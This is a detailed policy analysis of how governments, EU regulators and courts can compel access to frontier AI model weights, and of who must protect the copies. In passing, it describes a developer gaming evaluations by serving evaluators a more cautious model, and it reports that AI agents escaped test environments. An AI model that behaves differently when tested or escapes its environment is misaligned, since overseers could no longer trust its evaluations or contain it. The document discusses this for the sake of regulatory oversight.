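A developer that doesn't know about a warrant cannot object to it, and the host can raise only some of the developer's objections. In 2016 Microsoft sued over secrecy orders, about two thirds of which had no end date. A federal judge let it argue that the orders violated its own freedom of speech, but not that they violated its customers' rights against unreasonable searches. Microsoft dropped the case in 2017, after the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most secrecy orders to a year. The department also advised them to request a business customer's data from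 the customer itself when this would not harm the investigation. Prosecutors who followed this advice would usually ask the developer, unless they suspected its management.

A Section 702 directive is secret from the start. The host can challenge it in the FISA court, but the target normally hears nothing.

The developer's best protection is to keep the encryption keys itself. A provider that cannot decrypt messages can hand over only the encrypted versions, as the anoni.net article points out. For model weights, this protection also depends on whether the host's machines can use the keys.

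| Who controls the keys | What the host can hand over | Can investigators avoid the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Readable weights | Yes |
| The developer, but the host's software can use them | Encrypted files, and perhaps readable weights from a running machine | Probably |
| The developer, with confidential computing | Encrypted files only, if the hardware is secure | Probably not |

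In the last case, investigators also need an order against the developer. A judge might forbid the developer to discuss that order publicly, but the developer's lawyers could still contest it.

### Britain's notices and the dispute with Apple

The British home secretary can require a communications provider to keep the ability to remove encryption that it applies, by giving it a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act defines providers broadly enough to include cloud companies. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

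Officials need a separate warrant to take data, because a notice does not itself authorize it. At least one kind of warrant would cover a weights file, since warrants for interfering with equipment extend to communications and "any other information" on a device. A notice could make such a warrant easier to carry out by stopping a host from adopting confidential computing that the host could not override.

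The dispute with Apple may show whether a notice can go that far. Early in 2025, newspapers reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud accounts. In February, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users. Apple gave no reason, and The Record noted that if the reason was a notice, the law would have prohibited Apple from saying so.

Apple took its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Singh and Johnson recorded in the tribunal's first judgment that the government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal refused. The case ended without a ruling on the power itself. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that statements by US leaders implied that Britain had since issued a revised notice. Apple has brought another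 claim, and Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals are pursuing their own.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had served a notice on Apple. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found the government had undermined its own secrecy by authorizing briefings to newspapers. The ruling does not cancel the notice, and its contents are still secret. British users still cannot use the withdrawn encryption, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

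The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Two of Apple's five grounds could matter for model weights. They concern whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If the government wins on the second point, it could more easily forbid a cloud host from giving up its access to a developer's weights.

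Other companies with an interest in the outcome may have no say. The tribunal refused to let WhatsApp intervene, according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*. It also excluded some of the parties, the campaign groups, from one part of the September hearing and all of them, including Apple, from another (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued on behalf of whoever was absent.

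### China's National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much less specific. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. Neither article is limited to communications or to a particular type of company, so both are broad enough to cover a request for model weights.

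Some lawyers argue that Article 7 states a general duty and that agencies still need a more specific legal basis to demand a particular file. They also point out that the law requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but a developer would have trouble enforcing it. It could not challenge a secret request in a court independent of the Communist Party, and its managers could be detained for obstructing intelligence work. The Chinese authorities can also pressure individuals, as they did when they stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country.

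American and British orders can be just as secret. The main difference is that Apple could sue the British government and win part of its case.

### How a foreign presence exposes weights

The most direct way for a developer to come under another country's law is to keep a copy of its model weights in a data centre there. Police who seize the machines may still gain little if the copy is encrypted and the keys are elsewhere.

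A government can order a local subsidiary to act and fine it if it refuses. The subsidiary's duty to produce its parent's files usually depends on whether it controls them. A sales office that can only send prompts to a model has no weights to hand over. Google DeepMind, by contrast, is based in London and helps to build Google's Gemini models. If its staff can copy Gemini's weights, a British order could require it to produce them even if the files are in the United States.

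Individual employees can also receive orders. For example, an engineer who can export weights might receive one while visiting family abroad. A developer can reduce this risk by removing the engineer's access before the trip or by requiring a colleague in another country to approve every export.

Having no office in a country only partly protects a developer from that country's legal orders. In 2015 Belgium's highest court upheld a €44,000 fine against Yahoo for refusing to identify email users, although Yahoo had no office there. The court reasoned that Yahoo took part in the Belgian economy by offering its service to people in the country. However, a government may struggle to enforce an order against a developer that has no staff or assets in its territory.

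These laws can also conflict. An American host that received a foreign demand for a developer's weights might break US law by complying and the foreign country's law by refusing. It would probably obey the law of the country that could punish it more severely, and it might not tell the developer that it had to choose.

### What secrecy hides

The companies in these disputes were fighting over emails, encryption keys, phones and cloud backups, not model weights. It is unclear whether any government has used a search or surveillance order to get frontier weights, and the lack of a known example is weak evidence that none has.

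Whether and when the public would learn of an order for model weights depends on the type of order. If prosecutors used weights as evidence in a criminal trial, the defence would learn about them and the public probably would too. Intelligence orders can stay secret for much longer. Yahoo challenged an order under Section 702's predecessor in 2008, but the public did not learn until 2014 that the government had threatened the company with fines of $250,000 a day. The FISA court reportedly renewed its approval of Section 702 collection in March 2026, and the order was still unpublished in early December.

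The public learned of Britain's notice to Apple partly because officials talked to newspapers and users lost a feature. Copying a weights file would not change anything customers could see. Companies' transparency reports would not help much either, because US law allows them to report national security orders only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, so a developer that had received one order for its weights could publish the same range as one that had received none.

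Congress could let developers report orders for model weights separately, after a delay of perhaps two years. Agencies would object that even a delayed report could reveal an investigation, because there are so few frontier developers. A combined figure for the whole industry would reduce that risk and still show whether governments use these powers to take weights.

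## Weights before regulators and courts

Regulators and civil courts can also make a developer give access to a model, usually to check whether the developer has followed a rule or to settle a dispute. The developer normally knows about the demand and can argue over its terms, unlike with a secret surveillance order. The European Union has the most explicit power of this kind. Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to demand access to a model's weights. American agencies and courts rely on older, general rules of evidence that cover almost any file, including weights.

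### How an Article 92 evaluation works

The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Until August, it depended on their goodwill for access to the models. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not yet offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings about it.

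The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the current wording of the power. The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). An evaluation would run roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and establishes a ground. It may need to check whether a developer is complying with the act because the documents it has already requested are insufficient. It may also investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.
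2. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access.
3. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work.
4. It adopts an access decision that gives the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fine. The decision must also specify the technical means, the components and the conditions of access, and it may set a minimum speed for the system.
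5. The developer provides the access, without technical or other limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

Investigations of EU-wide risk can cover only models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule for weights.

The experts can come from an open call, a standing list or the scientific panel. The Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. This could be awkward, because the people with the most practice at testing frontier models have often worked under contract for the companies that build them, but the regulation does not automatically exclude them. A developer can object that an expert lacks the necessary independence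 or skill, but it has no veto.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which some developers would rather pay than reveal a secret. But the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

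A developer can challenge an access decision in the EU's courts, but suing does not suspend the decision. The developer would also have to ask the court for an urgent suspension. As with an order under the Defense Production Act, a suspension would matter most if the developer had to deliver weights.

### Inspection in place or a copy

Article 2 of the regulation lists several kinds of access, and they place very different demands on the developer.

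| Access the Commission may request | What an evaluator could do with it | Does a copy of the weights have to move? |
|---|---|---|
| API | Test how the model responds | No |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that customers cannot | No |
| Source code | Examine the software that trains or runs the model | No |
| Model weights | Retrain the model or study its internals | Not necessarily |
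| Hosting infrastructure | Check which model is running and how the developer protects it | No |
| System state | Inspect and change what the system is holding in memory during a conversation | No |

The regulation does not specify whether "access to model weights" means examining them on the developer's machines or receiving the files. The access may include, but "is not limited to", every level that the developer grants its own employees. The Commission could therefore argue that it is entitled to a copy, particularly if some of the developer's engineers can export one.

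The developer has good arguments in reply. Access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, and under Article 78 of the AI Act authorities may request only strictly necessary data. Evaluators can run even their deepest tests on the developer's servers, so a delivered copy seems unnecessary.

A copy would still help if the Commission suspected that it was testing a different model from the one customers use, or if the developer was about to retire the model. A simpler way to address the suspicion is to use a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator could compare the hashes of the files under test with those of the files in commercial service. If the developer planned to retire the model, it could keep the files until the case ends. Inspection in place should therefore be the normal arrangement, though the regulation's wording does not guarantee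 it.

Cloud hosting also complicates access under Article 92, which is addressed to the developer. Anthropic cannot log in to the account where Amazon's Bedrock service keeps its copy of Claude, so it could not let the Commission in either. The Commission could evaluate the same model on machines that Anthropic runs, but it would learn little about how well Amazon guards its copy.

A developer could also receive contradictory orders, for example if a US directive like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from a model while the Commission was demanding access to it.

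### The dispute over logs

A company that protects weights needs logs of who has used them and how much data has left. Article 2 lets the Commission require a developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The Commission's draft would have required the developer to "disable and remove" such logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text drops the removal requirement and adds the condition of necessity.

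The Commission has good reason to want this, because a developer that reads the evaluator's prompts learns what the tests are. It could then train the model to pass them without making it safer, or recognize the evaluator's account and serve that account a more cautious version of the model. Even an honest developer might fix the failures it saw in the logs and leave similar ones in place.

The security objection is just as real. An expert copying weights looks much like one doing legitimate work, unless someone measures the data leaving the system. A thief with the expert's stolen password would be even harder to notice, because the developer would have agreed in advance not to watch that account.

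Measuring how much data leaves the system can often reveal copying without revealing the tests. If an evaluator sends 100,000 prompts and receives 2,000 tokens in reply to each, the answers total 0.8 gigabytes at about 4 bytes per token. The weights of a trillion-parameter model can take up 1,000 gigabytes, or 1,250 times as much. A meter on the outgoing connection would therefore expose an attempt to copy the weights all at once, without recording any prompts.

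The meter works less well when the evaluator studies activations. If a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 values of 2 bytes for every token, those answers generate 400,000 gigabytes of activations. Exporting 0.25% of them would take as much capacity as exporting the whole model. The evaluator would have to analyse the activations on the developer's machines and export only the results.

It seems best to separate the two kinds of log. The developer would stop recording the content of the tests, while a meter that neither side could alter would keep recording logins and the volume of data. The evaluator could keep its own full log, sealed unless someone suspected a theft. Read literally, the regulation would let the Commission have the meter switched off too, since the meter also tracks the Commission's access. But the Commission would struggle to show that switching it off was necessary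 to keep the tests secret.

If the Commission received its own copy of the weights, the developer's logs could no longer reveal either the tests or a theft.

### Who protects what the Commission receives

Article 3 of the regulation requires outside experts to commit to keeping sensitive information confidential and to maintaining appropriate security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess these protocols beforehand and may dismiss an expert who does not maintain adequate protection. The regulation does not define "appropriate", so a developer that guards its weights against state hackers cannot tell from the text whether the expert must do the same.

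The Commission's own duties come mainly from Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity and the deletion of data that authorities no longer need. The regulation extends the same rules to the experts.

Articles 8 and 9 of the regulation protect business secrets once the European Commission has opened proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission must then give the accused developer access to its evidence file, which may include competitors' documents. Named outside lawyers and experts can see unredacted documents but may not pass them to the developer. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. These rules were written for documents and do not set out how the Commission should store a model during an evaluation that never leads to proceedings.

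Attackers do target the Commission. According to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), the Commission took several applications offline as a precaution after detecting an attack on 22 October that misused a publicly available AI tool. In November a spokesperson said there was no evidence so far of a breach affecting the Commission's staff as a whole. He did not identify the systems involved, and no report connects the attack to the AI Office or to any developer's model. AI developers are attacked too, so one incident does not show that the Commission would protect weights less well than they do, but it is a reason not to give the Commission a copy when an inspection would be enough. When reporters asked in May how the Commission would secure access to frontier models, the same spokesperson promised the necessary precautions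 but gave no details.

The AI Office may also lack the staff for this work. Forty of its 140 staff members work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Protecting a frontier model against a determined state would need its own sizeable team of specialists.

### What the Commission has asked for so far

No Article 92 access decision had become public by early December 2026. The Commission started with requests for information, which Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates to 24 August. (Mondaq puts them on 29 August, but the press had already reported them by then.)

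TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the safety requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and that about 20 others received questions on copyright. Other accounts say the copyright group alone included more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

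Some of the questions were about the security of the weights. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model, including how they physically protect their infrastructure. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that a company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine. None of these accounts describes a request for the weights themselves.

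On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She described formal investigations as a possible next step.

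Her remark comes close to describing the legal ground for an evaluation. Article 92 allows one when documents are insufficient, and more documents from a company may not be enough if the company does not know what its model did. Even so, the Commission would probably want logs, test environments and unreleased versions more than a copy of the weights.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone will miss important evidence. The weights don't show how a developer defined "safe", which evaluations it treated as conclusive or when it decided to stop testing. She proposes a public classification that would make developers reveal these decisions. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the laboratories, where officials could watch such decisions being made.

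The AI Office is still working out how long-term access should work. On 27 November it invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators would rarely need to take anything out of the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether they should see training data, internal logs and models that the developer uses only internally. It also asks how to resolve disputes over scope, and on what grounds a developer could delay publication of the results.

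### Audits and inquiries in the United States

So far, American state laws mainly require documents from frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights and use outside evaluators. It does not give the state or an auditor the right to inspect a model. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

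A legal requirement for an audit does not by itself settle what the auditor may see. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own security policy needs staff interviews, access records and perhaps a demonstration that an alarm works, and would learn almost nothing more from the weights. An auditor who has to confirm the model's abilities needs to run it, but can do so on the developer's servers. A legislature could prevent most disputes by specifying the access auditors should have and ruling out delivery of the weights.

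The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader powers. In September 2026, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Such investigations are normally confidential, so it is unclear what the FTC has demanded. Its rules let it require documents, written answers and testimony, as well as electronic media to inspect, copy, test or sample, which would include weights. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to persuade a federal court to enforce the demand.

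In an inquiry into whether companies misled the public about safety, internal emails and test results would usually reveal more than the model. The FTC's 2024 study of cloud partnerships likewise relied on contracts and internal documents.

### How a party in a lawsuit gets access

In an American civil case, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The rules cover documents, electronic files and physical objects, and a party may ask to inspect, copy, test or sample them. To get at a model's weights it would proceed like this:

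1. It sends a written request that describes what it wants. The developer normally has 30 days to respond.
2. The developer can object that the weights are irrelevant, that producing them would be too burdensome or that they are a trade secret. Secrecy alone does not entitle it to refuse.
3. If the two sides cannot agree, the requesting party asks the judge to compel disclosure. The judge considers how important the evidence is and whether the burden is proportionate.
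4. A protective order then limits who may see the evidence and how.

A party can also subpoena a cloud host that is not involved in the case. The host is normally free to warn the developer, unlike a host that receives a criminal or intelligence order with a secrecy requirement.

How much a party needs the weights depends on its claim. A newspaper that wants to prove that a model memorized its articles can test this through an interface by prompting the model and checking whether it repeats them. Token probabilities, which an interface can also provide, would make the test more sensitive because they can show that the model assigns a high probability to the newspaper's exact wording even when it doesn't output it.

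Weights are much more relevant if one company accuses another of stealing them. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should have very different weights even if they behave alike. If the files match closely, one almost certainly came from the other. Each company could compute a hash of its files and compare it with the other's without revealing anything else. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this only detects an unaltered copy. Otherwise a neutral expert would need both sets of weights to compare them directly.

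### Protective orders and isolated computers

Protective orders usually sort evidence into tiers. The opposing company's own staff can see ordinary confidential documents, but only outside lawyers and approved experts can see the most sensitive ones. Source code often has its own tier, and parties can agree to put weights in it.

The federal court for Northern California, where many AI companies fight their cases, publishes a model order for such disputes. Under the order, source code stays in a locked room, on a secured computer that is not connected to the internet or to other machines. The other side's experts read the code there and cannot copy it to any device, but they can ask for printouts of limited portions that they need for court filings. The company that owns the code may watch them only to make sure that they do not record or copy it, and not to find out what they are looking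 for. A similar compromise would suit an Article 92 evaluation.

This arrangement would need some changes for a frontier model. Source code fits on a laptop, but a 1,000-gigabyte model needs at least five chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. The isolated computer would have to be a small cluster, which the developer or its cloud host would probably have to supply. Printing poses little risk, because a trillion weights would fill 200 million pages at 5,000 numbers per page.

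When a case ends, the parties normally have to return or destroy protected material and certify that they did. A judge can punish anyone who breaks the protective order, including the lawyers, so it is a stronger commitment than most contracts. It can still fail through carelessness. In Apple's patent case against Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers failed to black out all the confidential terms of Apple's licences in an expert report. They put the report on a server that Samsung's staff could reach, and it spread to more than 50 employees. In 2014 a magistrate judge ordered the law firm to pay the costs of the breach, but this could not undo the disclosure.

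### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The lawsuit has led to several well-documented disputes over access, mainly to training data and users' conversations rather than weights.

OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on virtual machines that it controlled. In November 2024 the plaintiffs told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the experts' programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its original folders and file names. The plaintiffs saw no reason to believe that the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the plaintiffs had requested and denied that any files were lost. Experts who work on an opponent's machines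 depend on the opponent to preserve their work.

Authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to a stricter arrangement for its training data. Their representatives could examine the data in a secure room on a computer without internet access.

The Times also wanted to test the models. OpenAI proposed that an expert send prompts through its API, with free use capped at $15,000, which the newspaper argued was far too little. This dispute over the cost of API access did not require OpenAI to hand over the weights.

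In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations from ordinary users, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that almost all of them were unrelated to the case. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Both judges found that removing identifying details and keeping the conversations under a protective order were enough to protect users' privacy.

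No published order seems to have required a frontier developer to give its weights to an opponent in court. This is somewhat reassuring, since plaintiffs in copyright cases have had a strong reason to examine models, but it does not show that judges would refuse such a request. In most of these cases, training data and outputs were better evidence, so plaintiffs did not need to press for the weights. A dispute over stolen weights would be a harder test of whether judges would refuse, because the weights themselves would be evidence.

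### Orders to seize or destroy a model

A court can take control of files before it decides a case. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can ask a federal judge to have allegedly stolen material seized without warning the person who has it, though the judge may do this only in extraordinary circumstances. The court must then secure the material and keep any storage device off the internet until a hearing, unless both sides agree otherwise. A court that seized model weights would become another holder of them, with an unusually clear duty to keep its copy offline.

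Under copyright law, an American court may order the destruction of infringing copies, and of articles used to make them, at the end of a case. The New York Times has asked for this remedy against every GPT model trained on its work. The judge would not have to grant it, and might well award money instead if destroying a model would hurt millions of innocent users.

Two European courts gave different answers within a week on whether model weights are an infringing copy. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that the Stable Diffusion model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs it was trained on. On 11 November a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about German song lyrics. It found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, because simple prompts could retrieve them, and that this counted as reproduction.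 The rulings may differ partly because of the evidence, since some models memorize particular works much more closely than others.

Anthropic's settlement with book authors, announced in September 2025, left the issue unresolved. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but it did not have to destroy Claude.

The FTC has gone further with smaller companies. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo app had allegedly misled users about facial recognition. The company had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos and confirm this under penalty of perjury. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms built with them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

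That duty toward third parties would be essential for a frontier model. An order against OpenAI alone might leave copies with Microsoft, with cloud hosts abroad and on the Los Alamos supercomputer. A court can bind a company's agents and anyone who knowingly helps it to disobey, but someone would still have to find and delete each copy. A court might be unable to order the government's copy deleted, because copyright owners can sue the US government only for money. A model that another developer had trained on the destroyed model's outputs would also survive, unless the order covered it.

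Parties to a lawsuit must preserve evidence while the case continues, so a developer may have to keep an old model that it would otherwise have deleted. In the Times case, the court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had asked it to delete, and the duty to save new conversations lasted until late September. A similar order for weights would require a developer to keep guarding a model that it no longer sold.

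## Security duties of third parties that hold weights

A developer's security rules bind its own staff, but a cloud host, licensee or customer with a copy of the weights has only the security duties that its contract or the law imposes. The developer can extend its rules to these holders with a flow-down clause, which requires each recipient to accept the security duties and impose them on anyone it shares the weights with. The US Defense Department has used such a clause for years, which provides some evidence of how well these clauses work.

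### How the US defence clause works

The department's standard clause is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified but sensitive material that a contractor receives or produces for a defence contract. Engineering drawings and source code can both qualify. The clause works as follows:

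1. The department puts the clause in its contract with a company. The company has to work out which of its data the clause covers and where that data is stored. It cannot rely only on the department's labels, as the legal news site JD Supra warns.
2. The company applies NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The department currently holds contractors to Revision 2, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting (DFARS 252.204-7012)*. That revision has 110 requirements.
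3. If the company stores the data with an outside cloud provider, it must make sure that the provider meets the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate, the government's middle tier for cloud security. The provider must also follow the clause's rules on incidents.
4. If the company discovers a cyber incident, it must report it to the department within 72 hours. It must keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report and give the department any further access it needs for a forensic investigation.
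5. The company copies the whole clause into every subcontract that involves the protected data, including the paragraph that requires the copying. A subcontractor reports incidents directly to the department and gives the company above it the report number.

Because of the last step, the clause can extend to any number of subcontractors without the department negotiating with any of them. But a company that shared data with a subcontractor is entitled only to the incident report's reference number, so it may know less about a breach than the department does. An AI developer would want the full report from anyone who lost its weights.

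The clause does not provide for routine audits. A separate programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), checks whether companies comply, as Summit 7's *DFARS 7012* explains. PreVeil's *What is DFARS 7012?* reports that on 13 July 2026 the department suspended the programme's next phase, which would have required outside assessors. (Both companies sell compliance services.) Contractors must still meet the standard, but for now the department seems to rely mostly on their self-assessments.

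### Where defence chains have failed

Self-assessment can be badly wrong. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave its own security a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. The company had also used an outside email host for more than four years without making sure that the host met the cloud standard. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

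There is no reliable public figure for compliance across the industry. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87 per cent had scores below 70. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services, so it had a reason to emphasize bad results. A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general had reached a similar conclusion. It found weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication at the contractors it examined. It also found that the department did not know how much of its information contractors held.

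Subcontractors can hold sensitive data without the means to protect it. In 2016 hackers stole about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 fighter and other military equipment from an Australian aerospace firm with about 50 employees, four levels down from the main defence contract. American export rules restricted the data, but the firm had only one person responsible for IT, and some of its systems still used default passwords.

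If each company in a chain of four has a 90 per cent chance of passing on the duties properly and meeting them, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A developer should therefore keep its chains short, and for frontier weights it may be best to forbid any onward transfer.

### Would the defence clause cover model weights?

The clause probably does not cover most frontier weights, because it applies to information that a company receives or develops for a defence contract, and developers train their main models for commercial customers. Summit 7 also points out that the clause does not apply to purchases of commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include an unmodified model.

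The defence clause covers only unclassified systems, as the department clarified in the Federal Register (2016), and other rules protect classified ones. The clause therefore would not cover Claude Gov on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic listed it in February 2026, even though Anthropic adapted the model for national security work. The clause would most clearly apply to a model that a contractor had trained further on controlled military data and kept on an ordinary company network.

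Even where the clause applies, its standard may be too low for frontier weights. It does not require SP 800-172, a supplement NIST wrote for information that the most capable attackers are likely to target. The clause also defines a cyber incident as something done "through the use of computer networks", so an employee who walked out with a disk might not trigger the 72-hour report.

### What developers' policies require of partners

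Anthropic used to have an explicit rule for partners' systems. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its models would meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic uses for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The rule covered both safeguards against misuse and the security of the weights.

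Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, omits the rule. The company now has its Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. It also plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to report noteworthy changes. Partners' copies may therefore be as safe as before, but the policy no longer specifically requires Anthropic to check them.

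The controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report are hard to apply to some partners. Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing the weights, and a second employee must approve access requests. On Amazon Bedrock, however, Amazon's staff run the account that holds the model, and Anthropic cannot enter it. The report's controls presumably cover Anthropic's own systems, and any equivalent duties for Amazon would be in an unpublished contract.

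Anthropic's staff and an outside critic have disagreed about whether the policy protects weights from the hosts themselves. In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He thought such a team could, with an executive's approval, get physical access to the machines that run Claude. He considered an attempt unlikely but not absurd, and estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that one of the three companies would think it worth the risk within a year.

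Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments. His colleague Holden Karnofsky argued that the policy did not cover the threat Habryka described, because it had excluded "sophisticated insiders" since May 2025. The policy defined these as insiders who had access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

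Habryka and Karnofsky read that definition differently. Habryka had assumed that insiders were Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people. He estimated that the term would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included everyone with access to the hosts' machines. Karnofsky had in mind only people authorized to access the weights themselves, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners qualified. He said he would push for a clarification in the next version.

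Habryka's reading of the text is better, since most people would not call an Amazon technician an Anthropic insider. Karnofsky may still be right about the practical danger, because someone who can reach a machine can't necessarily copy a model from it unnoticed. Anthropic kept the same definition in its February 2026 risk report without explaining whether it covers a host's staff. A contract with a host should avoid this problem by listing which jobs allow access to the weights.

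OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security, including access controls and outside audits, once a model reaches its "High" level of capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, to prevent the exfiltration of weights. Neither version seems to have a separate rule for copies on a partner's systems. The general rules might cover those copies, but the partner has no duty to follow either framework unless its contract requires it to.

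### Statutes and codes

Developers' voluntary policies became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI. The resulting laws also place their main duties on developers rather than on third parties that hold weights.

The EU comes closest to covering partners' copies. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. If the model runs in a host's data centre, the provider would probably need to put security terms in the hosting contract. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, should also encrypt unreleased weights, protect them while the model is running, and keep a register of every device and location where they are stored, which would include partners' systems.

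The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the act. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed it. Amazon's signature covers the models Amazon itself provides, so it does not clearly oblige Amazon to protect Claude.

California's SB 53 requires a safety framework that covers "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" of unreleased weights. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The law is weaker on reporting, because theft of weights seems to count as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report a partner's loss of a model that nobody has yet misused. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

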